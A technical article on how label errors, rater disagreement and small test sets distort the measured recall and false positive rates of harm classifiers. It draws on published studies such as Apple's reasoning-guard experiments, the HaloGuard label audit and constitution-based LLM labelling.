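Some tests have no items labelled harmless, and the developer counts unlabelled traffic as harmless. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) prove in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that equivalent equations hold for such tests. β is then the prevalence of harm in the traffic. If that is 2%, no classifier can have a measured recall above 50% at a measured FPR of 1%, even if every item labelled harmful is labelled correctly.

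### When errors depend on the score

Raters probably make more mistakes on borderline comments than on obvious ones, so label errors are unlikely to be independent of a good classifier's scores. This can make the distortion much smaller than it would be if the errors were independent.

Raters' misses lower measured recall much less if they are confined to mild comments. In the test with 1,100 harmful comments, suppose the 200 that raters missed are all among the 400 mildest. A perfect classifier that also ranks harmful comments by severity flags the 700 worst first, without a measured false alarm. Half of the next 400 are wrongly labeled harmless, so the classifier can flag 20 of them before it reaches the ten false alarms allowed at an FPR of 0.1%. Its measured recall is then 71%, and at an FPR of 1% it is 80%. With independent errors, those figures were 4.5% and 45%. The AUC only rises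 from 0.94 to 0.95, if the 100 harmless comments wrongly marked harmful are scattered at random among the other harmless comments in the ranking.

The classifier gets this benefit only if it ranks harm by severity. If it gives mild and severe harm the same near-certain score, it flags them in random order, and its measured recall falls back to 4.5% and 45%, even though it still separates harmful comments from harmless ones perfectly.

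A classifier can also make the same mistakes as the raters, and it then looks better than it is. A classifier that copied every label in the newspaper's test would have a measured recall of 100% with no false alarms. It would actually catch 900 of the 1,100 harmful comments (82%) and flag 100 of the 9,900 harmless ones (1%).

Foody gives a less extreme example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The classifier's true recall is 80% and its true FPR is 20%. The reference labels are wrong for 10% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative ones. Foody considers both label errors that are independent of the classifier's mistakes and label errors that occur only on cases the classifier also gets wrong.

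| | True value | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| FPR | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% | 65% |

The classifier and the number of wrong labels are the same in both tests. Shared errors can even make a useless classifier look good. In another of Foody's simulations, a classifier that guesses at random is tested against labels with 30% shared errors. If half the cases are positive, its measured recall is 80% at an FPR of 20%.

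Training and test labels are most likely to share mistakes when the same raters, or the same language model, supply both. Two related language models could also make the same mistakes. The self-assessment method tested on Claude Fable 5 is at risk of this problem because another prompted model supplied the reference labels. High recall at a low FPR is therefore weak evidence of good labels unless the test labels come from an independent source.

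### When four comments set the threshold

The calculations so far assume that the test set is large. With 400 comments labelled harmless, an FPR of 1% allows four false alarms, so the fifth-highest score among them sets the threshold. Even if every label is right, a different sample of 400 would give a different threshold.

Yao and colleagues describe a rule for this sampling error. If a threshold allows k false alarms among n harmless test items, the chance that its true FPR exceeds a limit f is the chance of getting k or fewer successes in n trials that each succeed with probability f. This is exact if no two items have the same score. For four false alarms among 400 harmless comments and a limit of 1%, the chance is 63%, and the true FPR will usually be between 0.5% and 2.3%. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the newspaper would have to set the threshold high enough to allow no false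 alarms on the 400 comments. For a limit of 0.1%, allowing no false alarms would be enough only if the test had at least 2,995 harmless comments.

The effect on measured recall can be large. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a benchmark classifier, separate from their screening system for genome-editing plans, that distinguishes toxin-like protein sequences from benign ones. With 362 benign sequences, the closest they could get to an FPR of 1% was 1.105%, or four false alarms. Recall was 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 89%. With 482 toxin-like sequences, the interval would have been about four points either way if the threshold had been fixed in advance and the sequences had been unrelated. The actual interval is wider because a few benign sequences set the threshold and many of the sequences resemble one another.

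Label errors add to the uncertainty in measured recall. If β is 2%, about eight of the 400 comments labelled harmless are harmful. A perfect classifier's threshold can fall until it reaches the fifth-highest score among those eight, and the share of correctly labelled harmful comments that score above that point depends on chance. With α at 10%, measured recall averages 50%, but it would be below 26% for one perfect classifier in 20 and above 73% for another one in 20.

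### Why reasoning lowered recall in Apple's tests

In an October 2025 study at Apple, Chegini and colleagues compared classifiers with and without written reasoning and attributed the loss of recall to overconfidence. Their results also depend on benchmark labels, so wrong labels are another possible cause.

For their main safety experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on about 127,600 safety examples with reasoning traces. The score was the probability the model gave to the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe". They tested the model in both modes, reasoning and direct, on nine sets of prompts or chatbot responses.

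| Test set | 1% FPR, no reasoning | 1% FPR, reasoning | 0.1% FPR, no reasoning | 0.1% FPR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 63.0% | 27.3% | 40.1% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 42.1% | 19.0% | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| AegisSafetyTest | 53.4% | 22.4% | 50.4% | 14.2% |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 60.2% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| WildGuardTest responses | 21.2% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| BeaverTails | 30.7% | 8.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
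| SafeRLHF | 13.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench | 21.2% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| XSTest | 78.2% | 0.0% | 55.1% | 0.0% |
| Average, weighted by size | 40.0% | 13.8% | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered average AUC from 0.884 to 0.855. Part of the accuracy gain seems to come from the default threshold of 0.5, which worked poorly for the direct mode on some test sets. On OpenAI Moderation, for example, the direct mode had a higher AUC than the reasoning mode (0.950 vs. 0.921) but lower accuracy (67% vs. 81%).

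Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, while direct answers often scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also stopped the reasoning after each token and asked for a verdict. In one case, the model's probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Averaged over all false alarms, this probability rose steadily towards 100%.

Extreme scores alone can't explain the loss. If reasoning turned every 0.7 into 0.99 and every 0.8 into 0.999, the order of the texts would stay the same, and so would recall at every FPR. Recall falls only if some harmless texts move above harmful ones in the ranking, or if so many texts share the top score that no threshold can separate them. The averaged probabilities don't show that the ranking changed this way, because the researchers averaged over texts that the model ended up calling unsafe,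 and those probabilities had to finish above 50%. To find out, we would need to compare how far the probabilities rose for texts that really were harmful.

Na also found that a guard model that reasons had lower recall at a strict FPR, and has evidence that the reasoning often comes after the decision. When Na sampled a new chain of reasoning for the same input, the majority verdict changed only about 5% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state gave nearly the same verdict early in the reasoning as at the end. This makes it less plausible that the model generally becomes more certain as it reasons, but it doesn't directly contradict the Apple result, because false alarms could be among the cases where reasoning does change the verdict.

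Better evidence for overconfidence comes from an experiment that changed only the instructions. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, its recall at an FPR of 1% rose from 21.5% to 40.1% when it reasoned before answering. The labels were the same in both runs, so wrong labels can't have limited recall to 21.5%, unless the new instruction also made the model agree more with the labelling mistakes.

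Label errors that are independent of the scores can't explain the gap between the two modes either. Both modes were evaluated against the same labels, and the direct mode reached 40.0% recall, so the highest recall possible with those labels must have been at least 40.0%, apart from sampling error.

Errors on borderline texts could explain some of the gap, though. If the direct mode scores severe harm above mild harm, it can reach a high recall before the threshold drops to the texts that raters were likely to mislabel. A reasoning mode that is almost certain about both kinds loses that order, like the perfect classifier whose measured recall fell from 71% to 4.5%. On this account, wrong labels and overconfidence lower the measured recall only in combination.

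Some of the Apple results fit this account. Three reasoning models, tested without fine-tuning, all lost a larger share of their recall when they reasoned about safety than when they reasoned about whether answers matched their source documents. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's recall at an FPR of 1% fell from 31.7% to 8.1% on safety, but only from 51.8% to 39.2% on the document task. People probably disagree less about whether a document supports an answer than about whether an answer is harmful. Another possible explanation is that reasoning helps more on the document task. On CovidQA, one of that task's test sets, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%.

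Label errors are a less plausible explanation for the XSTest results. The published rates fit a set of 78 harmful and 368 harmless responses, so an FPR of 1% allows three false alarms. Within that limit, the direct mode catches 61 harmful responses and the reasoning mode catches none. Sampling error in the threshold can't account for this, because the reasoning mode catches only two even at an FPR of 5%, which allows 18 false alarms. At its default threshold, it catches 76, with 66 false alarms. For label errors to explain the reasoning mode's low recall at low FPRs, raters would have had to miss harm in at least 19 responses that the model scored among the most harmful in the set.

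Tied scores are a more likely explanation for the zero. If the model's most confident verdicts all round to the same score, a threshold must flag all of them or none. Chegini and colleagues saw a similar result when they asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Recall at an FPR of 1% was zero on five of the nine safety sets without reasoning and on four with it, although the stated numbers ranked texts in much the same order as the probabilities did. But even with ties broken at random on XSTest, the reasoning mode would probably catch only three or four harmful responses within the FPR limit, far fewer than 61.

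Overconfidence seems to be the main cause, though label errors may make the problem worse on the more contested sets. Other studies of overconfidence don't show how much worse. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for example, reports that some of the most accurate guard models also make many wrong predictions with more than 90% confidence. But the paper counts a prediction as wrong when it disagrees with the benchmark's label, so a model that confidently recognised harm the raters had missed would be counted as overconfident.

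A relabelling experiment could separate the two causes. Trained reviewers would judge the texts labelled harmless that each mode scored highest, mixed with texts labelled harmful, without seeing the labels or scores. They would need to cover both modes, because correcting only one mode's false alarms would favour that mode. They would also need to review well past the top 1%, because each correction brings a new text into the group that sets the threshold. The researchers would then recalculate each mode's recall. If overconfidence is the cause, the reviewers will confirm most of the labels and the gap in recall will remain. If wrong labels are the cause, the reviewers will find that many of the reasoning mode's false alarms are harmful, and the gap will shrink.

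Reviewers could start by rechecking the texts that a model flags both with and without reasoning. When Chegini and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning, its direct answers flagged 1,095 texts labeled safe. Reasoning corrected 705 of these false alarms and added 63 new ones, so 390 of the remaining 453 occurred in both modes. Some of those 390 are probably the model's mistakes, and some may be harm that the raters missed. On XSTest, reviewers could check all 66 of the fine-tuned model's false alarms in a day.

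## Reviewing disputed labels and tightening definitions

If wrong labels are lowering a classifier's score, a developer can have reviewers recheck the items on which the classifier and the labels disagree, or write more precise rules so that raters make fewer mistakes. Rechecking labels makes the test more accurate but doesn't change how much harm the classifier catches. New rules can change the recall ceiling because they change which label counts as correct.

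### An audit of 1,420 errors

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small classifiers that Astroware AI released in July 2026 to screen requests to chatbots. The company trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", its long written policy on what counts as harmful. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller classifier missed 9.5% of the requests labelled harmful and flagged 4.3% of those labelled harmless. The developers then reviewed 1,420 apparent errors from two rounds of testing. They decided that the label was wrong in 731 cases and the classifier was wrong in 648, and they left 41 ambiguous cases unresolved.

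The developers judged that wrong labels accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. The mislabeled misses were requests they considered harmless, such as "Write a plan for world domination". These percentages and the totals imply that they reviewed about 930 misses and 490 false alarms, so only about 15 false alarms came from wrong labels. With the labels corrected, the smaller classifier's miss rate fell to 3.1% and its FPR to 3.2%.

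The audit gives rough minimums for α, the share of items labelled harmful that are harmless, and β, the share of items labelled harmless that are harmful. If the percentages apply to all of the smaller classifier's errors, α is at least 77% of 9.5%, or about 7%, and β is at least 3% of 4.3%, or about 0.13%. Both could be higher, because the developers didn't check the labels that the classifier agreed with.

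A high α mostly lowers measured recall. Only β can make a correct flag look like a false alarm, and the audit found very few such cases. The developers judged that 97% of the false alarms were classifier errors.

This evidence is weaker for very strict thresholds. The mislabelled requests could make up at most 13% of the false alarms at an FPR of 1%, but if they were the highest-scoring ones, they could make up all of the false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%. The developers would have to break down the 15 or so mislabelled false alarms by score to find out how many remain at the stricter threshold.

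The fall in FPR from 4.3% to 3.2% is also doubtful. According to the paper, the number of false alarms hardly changed, but the group of harmless requests grew when the developers moved mislabelled requests into it. For this to lower the FPR so much, the benchmarks would need almost five requests labelled harmful for every one labelled harmless. Apparent misses would then outnumber false alarms by about ten to one, but the ratio in the audit was less than two to one. With the audit's ratio, the FPR would fall only to about 4%. The published rates may be averages over several benchmarks, which could explain the mismatch. The paper also gives two sets of uncorrected error rates for the larger classifier: an FPR of 3.5% with a miss rate of 9.6%, and an FPR of 4.7% with a miss rate of 7.7%.

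The developers judged every case by their own constitution, which is also the policy they trained the classifier to follow. Some of the "mislabels" may therefore be differences between that policy and the benchmark's. For example, a request in Spanish about how to "stalk" Facebook photos was labeled harmful in the benchmark, but the developers considered it safe because looking at public photos is legal. The harmful label could still be reasonable under a strict rule on stalking.

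Another developer found a similar imbalance. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel 48,218 texts from public and private safety datasets, and checked samples of the new labels. The model changed 9,738 labels from harmful to harmless and 341 from harmless to harmful. If the paper's class totals were counted after relabelling, it changed 32% of the original harmful labels and 1.9% of the harmless ones.

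But 1.9% matters at a low FPR. If those figures were the true α and β, and the errors were independent of the scores, a perfect classifier tested on the original labels would have a measured recall of 35% at an FPR of 1%. A developer who looked only at the number of changes, 341, might wrongly decide they were too few to matter.

### Why reviewing only the disagreements flatters a classifier

Medical researchers have long known that it is misleading to recheck only the cases where a new test disagrees with an old one. They call this discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. US FDA guidance gives an invented example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. The new and old tests disagree on nine patients, so a laboratory gives those nine a third test that is always right. The third test agrees with the new test on eight of them, and the laboratory corrects the old results to match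 the third test.

| | Against the old test | After correcting the disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 91% | 98% | 86% |
| FPR | 2.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Overall agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

The third test made no mistakes, but correcting the old results moved measured recall further from its true value. Both original tests had missed the same six sick patients, and because the tests agreed, the laboratory never rechecked those patients and kept counting them as healthy.

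Rechecking only the disagreements can turn apparent errors into correct answers but not the reverse, so agreement rises however poor the third test is. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. In this example, coin flips would match the new test for four or five of the nine patients, raising agreement from 95.9% to about 98%.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, add that the corrected figures can be closer to the truth than the original ones. Wrong reference labels often make a good test look worse than it is, and discrepant resolution always makes it look better. Reviewers can't know which figure is closer without checking some of the cases where the test and the reference label agree.

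The same problem affects the HaloGuard audit. The developers call their corrected figures conservative because they continued to count unreviewed and ambiguous cases as errors. But they also counted every case where the classifier agreed with the label as correct. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests labeled harmful and 1,000 labeled harmless, and the classifier has the smaller model's error rates. The classifier and the labels agree that 905 requests are harmful. If 2% of those are actually harmless, the classifier has 18 uncounted false alarms, and its true FPR is about 5.5% instead of 3.9%. Such cases probably exist, since the developers found that the benchmarks often label harmless requests as harmful.

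Test makers can still learn from disagreements without changing a test's scores. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what further testing found about each disputed sample, but calculates the test's accuracy from the original results.

### When a classifier cleans its own test data

Letting the classifier decide which labels are wrong is even worse. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, studied this for Amazon's cloud business, where some fraudulent accounts are labeled "legitimate" because nobody has caught them yet. One way to clean the data is to relabel as fraud every account the model scores above a cut-off, chosen so that the total amount of fraud is correct.

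Tittelfitz proves that this method gives the lowest possible estimate of the FPR and the highest possible estimate of recall among cleaning methods that produce the right total, make the same number of mistakes and never remove a fraud label. This is because its mistakes are never random. If the model relabels every account it scores above 0.9 as fraud, the legitimate accounts it wrongly relabels are the ones it scored highest. Each was a false positive and now counts as a true positive, so the estimated FPR is exactly zero at any decision threshold of 0.9 or higher, whatever the true FPR is.

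Tittelfitz tested this on account registrations, using thresholds with a known false positive rate. The table also includes two other methods. CleanLab, a widely available program, relabels accounts that score higher than the average confirmed fraud account. The other method takes a vote among small models, each trained on a different slice of the training data.

| True FPR | Uncleaned labels | CleanLab | Vote of small models | Model cleans its own data |
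|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 4% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

The vote gave the closest estimate at every setting, but at a true FPR of 1% it still missed four-fifths of the false alarms. On a public set of card transactions, the vote correctly estimated 1.0%, while self-cleaning estimated 0.5%. On two other public datasets, both methods gave roughly correct estimates, so self-cleaning isn't always harmful. It does the most damage at strict thresholds, where an operator who trusted an estimate of 0.0% would lower the threshold and annoy far more people than intended.

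A harm classifier's developer could make the same mistake less obviously, for example by dropping test items as "mislabelled" when the classifier's confident predictions contradict their labels, or by using a closely related language model to correct the labels.

### Reviewing agreements too

The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues show how to combine the two. They sort the cases into four groups by the results of the two tests, have reviewers check a random sample from each group, and weight each checked case by the number of cases it represents.

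In one invented example, two tests sort 3,000 specimens into four groups of 200 to 1,800, and a laboratory checks 200 from each. The new test's estimated recall is 95.6% against the laboratory results, compared with 90% against the old test. Estimating recall as precisely by checking specimens at random would take about 1,450 checks instead of 800.

Suppose the newspaper does this with its test set of 1,000 comments labelled harmful and 10,000 labelled harmless, where α is 10% and β is 2%. Its classifier actually catches 45% of the harmful comments at an FPR of 0.1%. Measured against the labels, it appears to catch 40.5% at an FPR of 1%. If reviewers recheck only the 695 comments where the classifier and the labels disagree, and make no mistakes, measured recall becomes 50%. This is too high because the 110 harmful comments that both the raters and the classifier missed are still labelled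 harmless.

Those 110 are among 9,900 comments that the raters labelled harmless and the classifier didn't flag. If the reviewers check 400 of these at random and find four harmful ones, the newspaper will estimate recall at about 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 49%. They should also check a sample of the 405 comments that both the raters and the classifier called harmful, since any harmless ones are uncounted false alarms.

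Reviewers should see all these comments in random order, without the labels or scores. Reviewers who know that every comment was counted as a classifier error may look for reasons to defend or fault the classifier's decisions.

This works less well when harm is rare. If the newspaper samples 3,000 comments from a million that both the raters and the classifier passed, and finds no harm, the million could still contain about 1,000 harmful comments. Sampling more heavily from comments that score just below the threshold would help if most of the missed harm is there.

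A review also needs a reviewer who can tell which label is right. The FDA says that using a third test to settle a disagreement is of little or no use unless that test is the best available standard. If raters are split over a comment and no written rule applies, a second panel only adds more votes.

### Correcting for known rater errors

If a developer knows how often raters make mistakes, it can correct the scores without finding the individual mistakes. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formulas for medical tests. They amount to using one formula twice. Let r be the share of harmful items that raters label harmful, and f the share of harmless items that they label harmful. Then:

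truly harmful items = (items labelled harmful − f × all items) / (r − f)

Applying this to the whole test set gives the total number of harmful items, and applying it to the flagged items alone gives the number the classifier caught. The true recall and FPR follow from those two numbers.

Suppose the newspaper's raters label 495 of 10,000 comments harmful. The classifier flags 310 comments, of which the raters labelled 240 harmful and 70 harmless. Measured recall is 240 of 495, or 48%, and measured FPR is 70 of 9,505, or 0.74%. The newspaper knows its raters catch 80% of harmful comments and wrongly label 1% of harmless ones harmful.

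- All comments: (495 − 100) / 0.79 = 500 harmful.
- Flagged comments: (240 − 3.1) / 0.79 = 300 harmful, which leaves 10 false alarms.

The corrected recall is therefore 300 out of 500, or 60%, and the corrected FPR is 10 out of 9,500, or 0.11%. Most of the apparent false positives were harmful content that the raters had missed.

The correction is accurate only if the estimates of the two error rates are accurate. The next table shows how the results of the same test change if the newspaper's estimates of its raters' error rates are slightly wrong.

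| Assumed share of harm that raters catch | Assumed share of harmless comments they mark | Corrected recall | Corrected FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 60% | 0.11% |
| 77% | 1% | 60% | −0.02% |
| 83% | 1% | 60% | 0.22% |
| 80% | 0% | 48% | 0.11% |
| 80% | 2% | 79% | 0.11% |

A three-point error in the first rate doubles the corrected FPR or makes it negative, which is impossible, because the corrected FPR depends on the small difference between the 310 flagged comments and the roughly 300 harmful ones among them. To measure the first rate to within three points, the newspaper would need to test its raters on about 700 comments that it already knew to be harmful. Recall depends instead on the second rate, because when harm is rare, one more mistake per hundred harmless comments accounts for a large share of the comments that raters label harmful.

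One of Sherwin's examples shows the problem at a much higher FPR. It has 110 patients and an apparent FPR of 20%. If the reference test has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 15%, the corrected FPR is 14%. If the reference test has a recall of 75% and an FPR of 10%, the paper gives a corrected FPR of zero. The formula gives −1.5%, so those error rates can't be exactly right for those patients.

The formulas also assume that raters' mistakes are independent of the classifier's, which Hawkins and colleagues call "highly questionable" in most cases. If the newspaper's raters had caught 90% of the harm among the flagged comments instead of 80%, perhaps because that harm was more blatant, the formula would give an impossible estimate of about 338 harmful comments among the 310 flagged.

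More elaborate corrections have the same weakness. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) also allows for disagreement between the experts who read the results, and applies its method to brain-wave recordings that experts had interpreted without knowing the patient's history. The corrected FPR ranged from 19% to 36%, depending on the assumed accuracy of the reference readings. It is safer to publish corrected scores as a range over plausible error rates, and at an FPR of 0.1% that range will often include zero.

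### Labelling by opinion and labelling by rule

Correcting mistakes makes sense only if the labels were supposed to follow a standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* distinguishes two ways of labelling. In the descriptive approach, a developer asks raters for their own opinions to find out what people believe. In the prescriptive approach, the developer writes detailed rules and asks raters to apply them regardless of their own views. The paper argues that developers should choose one approach deliberately, and that many existing datasets mix the two without planning to and serve neither purpose well.

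A developer using the descriptive approach to label hate speech might give raters a loose definition and let them interpret it. With the prescriptive approach, the developer might spell out the hate speech laws of a particular region in the instructions, as *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) suggests.

The meaning of a disagreement depends on whether raters are giving opinions or applying a rule. If they are giving opinions, a 60–40 split reflects a division in public opinion, and "correcting" the minority's votes would falsify the result. If they are applying a rule, the same split means that some raters made a mistake or that the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix either. When a dataset mixes the two, the developer can't tell from the votes which kind of disagreement a split reflects.

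*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that data for training yes-or-no classifiers should ideally follow the prescriptive approach, because such classifiers need consistent labels. This is sensible for a platform that has to enforce one policy. The approach also raises the recall ceiling to 100% if the rules settle every case.

### Language models as labellers

Rules detailed enough to settle every case may be too long for people to apply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the technology company Cisco writes one document for each type of harm. The document on harassment has more than 300 lines of criteria, exceptions and worked examples. Language models help write it, and several models then apply it to real conversations. When models from different companies disagree, the staff look for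 the gap in the rules and add a ruling.

Berlin and Swanda gave the same documents to human annotators and to three language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Both groups labelled 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table shows how often three labellers did not all agree on whether the user intended harm.

| Type of harm | Three people | Three language models |
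|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The large gap for non-violent crime is about 118 conversations against 33. Much of it may come from the document's rule that piracy is a crime. Three of the four annotators didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and the paper mentions 100 similar cases. If the annotators split the same way on most of those, a short reminder about piracy would have removed most of the gap. On harassment and hate speech, people were nearly as consistent as the models.

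Human annotators made some more general mistakes. They often treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so they labeled a request to insult a Jewish classmate with racial slurs as hate speech but not as harassment. They also flagged alarming language that didn't meet the written criteria, such as a bomb threat with no identifiable target.

In a second experiment, six models labelled WildChat conversations, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full document. The largest improvement was on harassment, where disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about the user's intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. Other improvements were much smaller. For hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

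The drop in disagreements on harassment, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, matters for low-FPR testing. If one model supplies the labels and the other acts as the classifier, the higher rate could mean an FPR of up to 2.3%, while the lower rate keeps it below about 0.05%.

The low disagreement rate is much weaker evidence about recall. For each type of harm, the researchers used 200 suspicious conversations and 1,000 ordinary ones, then weighted the results to match real traffic, in which 0.88% of conversations were suspicious for harassment. A disagreement about one suspicious conversation therefore adds only 0.044 per 1,000 to the rate, so a rate of 0.4 per 1,000 means the two models still disagreed on about nine of the 200. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on about 23. Berlin and Swanda say that some of their results include as few as 16 positive cases of harassment.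 The long document appears to have resolved disagreement about the ordinary conversations but left a good deal of it about the ones most likely to be harassment.

Longer rules might not settle those cases either. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times across all the types of harm, and most of the disagreements in a sample checked by hand were truly ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Common examples were role-play involving real people and slurs in educational discussions. Such cases still limit recall, as contested comments do.

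A developer who used GPT-5.4 Nano to save money would also get a higher α. Nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on harassment about 14 times as often as GPT-5.4 Mini did. In 93% of Nano's disagreements with Opus across the experiment, Nano had flagged something that Opus hadn't, often because it matched a harmful word and ignored the exceptions.

### Consistent labels can be consistently wrong

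Three models may agree only because they learned the same tendencies. Berlin and Swanda compare models from different companies for this reason, but all six of their models come from only three companies and probably learned from much of the same text. If the models all misapply a rule in the same way, no disagreement will reveal the mistake. A classifier trained on their labels will then score well for repeating it.

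The rules can also be wrong, even when everyone applies them correctly. Cisco's first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, labels based on it missed 65% of the harassment, at an FPR of 1.7%. The misses included 17 requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians and six requests with general targets, such as one to "bully a child". All four human annotators had called these 23 requests harassment. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would have had a recall of 100% by Cisco's rules and 35% on HarmBench. The researchers found the problem because they had human labels to compare with. After several revisions to the document, the labels missed 48% of the harassment, at an FPR of 1.2%.

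In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) makes the more basic objection that efforts to minimise disagreement assume there is one correct answer. A platform can reply that users are better off if it decides similar cases the same way, even if there is no single correct answer. That justifies using a rule, but users may still reject the results.

The editors' rules classify 420 of the newspaper's 10,000 comments as harmful. If randomly chosen readers supply the labels, a classifier that applies those rules perfectly has a recall of only 45% at an FPR of 1.3%. Even if the editors rewrote their rules to cover the 420 comments that readers object to most, recall against readers' labels would rise only to 48%, at an FPR of about 1%.

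## Training on soft labels and on individual raters

A newspaper that keeps only a majority label or an editor's ruling discards the individual votes. If a developer trains on every vote instead, the classifier can learn which comments divide readers and which offend nearly everyone. This can't raise the recall ceiling, which depends on the comments, the raters and the reference label, but it could bring a real classifier closer to that ceiling, especially at a low FPR.

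### Four ways to use every vote

Suppose three readers rate a comment and two of them call it harmful. In hard-label training, the comment's target is 1. In soft-label training, the target is the observed share, s = 2/3. The classifier outputs a probability q, and training reduces the cross-entropy:

loss = −[s × log q + (1 − s) × log(1 − q)]

For a single comment, the loss is smallest when q = s.

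A developer can get the same effect by entering the comment in the training data three times, labeled harmful twice and harmless once. The three losses add up to three times the soft-label loss, so the two methods are equivalent if every comment has three raters. If the number of raters varies, repetition gives a comment with ten raters more weight than one with three.

Another approach is to predict each rater's vote separately. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a language model with one shared body and a small output layer, or head, for each rater. In training, each vote adjusts the shared body and the head of the rater who cast it. For a new comment, each head predicts its rater's vote, and the model outputs the majority prediction. Training the model took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for an ordinary classifier and 158 for a separate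 model per rater.

A comment's soft label depends on which raters happen to see it, and a model with a separate head for each rater can correct for this. Suppose half the raters in a pool would flag 90% of comments like the one about the councillor, and the other half would flag 30%. The rater fraction η is 0.60, but if three raters from the stricter half see a comment, its soft label will be 0.9 on average. A model with heads can average its predictions for everyone in the pool, including raters who never saw the comment.

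At a low FPR, the way the developer combines the heads matters. If three heads each vote yes or no, the score has only four possible values, and every comment that all three heads flag ties for the highest score. Averaging the heads' probabilities avoids most of these ties.

Each head needs enough votes to learn from, which rules out heads for data like Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey, where most of the 17,280 participants rated about 20 comments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) models this dataset much as a film service models its customers' ratings. Each rater is represented by a set of learned numbers and by demographic group, so the model can also learn from similar raters. It combines this information with the text of a new comment to predict how that person would rate it. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws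 many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each one and takes the median of the averages.

This kind of model can handle thousands of raters with few labels each, according to *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on rater disagreement.

### With unlimited data, the ranking is the same

With enough data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy training makes the score q equal to the average target of comments with the same text. For soft labels, that average is η. For majority labels from panels of three, it is 3η² − 2η³, which increases with η. Comments with η values of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95 would score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95 after training on soft labels, and 0.22, 0.65 and 0.99 after training on majority labels.

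The two classifiers rank the comments in the same order, so they have the same ROC curve. The newspaper would need a different threshold for each to get an FPR of 1%, but it would flag the same comments. Neither kind of training can exceed the ceiling on recall measured against readers' votes, which a ranking by η already reaches.

Real classifiers pick up some information about disagreement from majority labels alone. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian et al., 2024) trained classifiers on three datasets of offensive or hateful posts, with one label per post. The classifiers never saw the vote counts, but they were less confident in the reference label when raters had disagreed. The correlation between confidence and agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.45.

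The theoretical result assumes that the classifier sees everything the raters saw. Suppose one comment offends 40% of readers in any thread. Another offends 76% of readers in half the threads where it appears, and nobody in the rest. On average, 38% of readers object to the second comment, so a classifier that sees only the text and learns from soft labels will rank it below the first. But panels of three will call the second comment harmful by majority vote 43% of the time, compared with 35% for the first, so a classifier trained on hard labels will rank it higher. Each ranking is correct when the classifier is evaluated against the kind of label it was trained on.

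### What majority labels hide at the top of the scale

With limited data, hard labels are at a disadvantage in the range of η that most affects recall at low false positive rates. By majority vote, panels of three label 89.6% of comments with an η of 0.80 harmful, and 99.3% of those with an η of 0.95. A 15-point difference in the share of readers who consider a comment harmful therefore becomes a difference of less than 10 points in how often such comments are labeled harmful.

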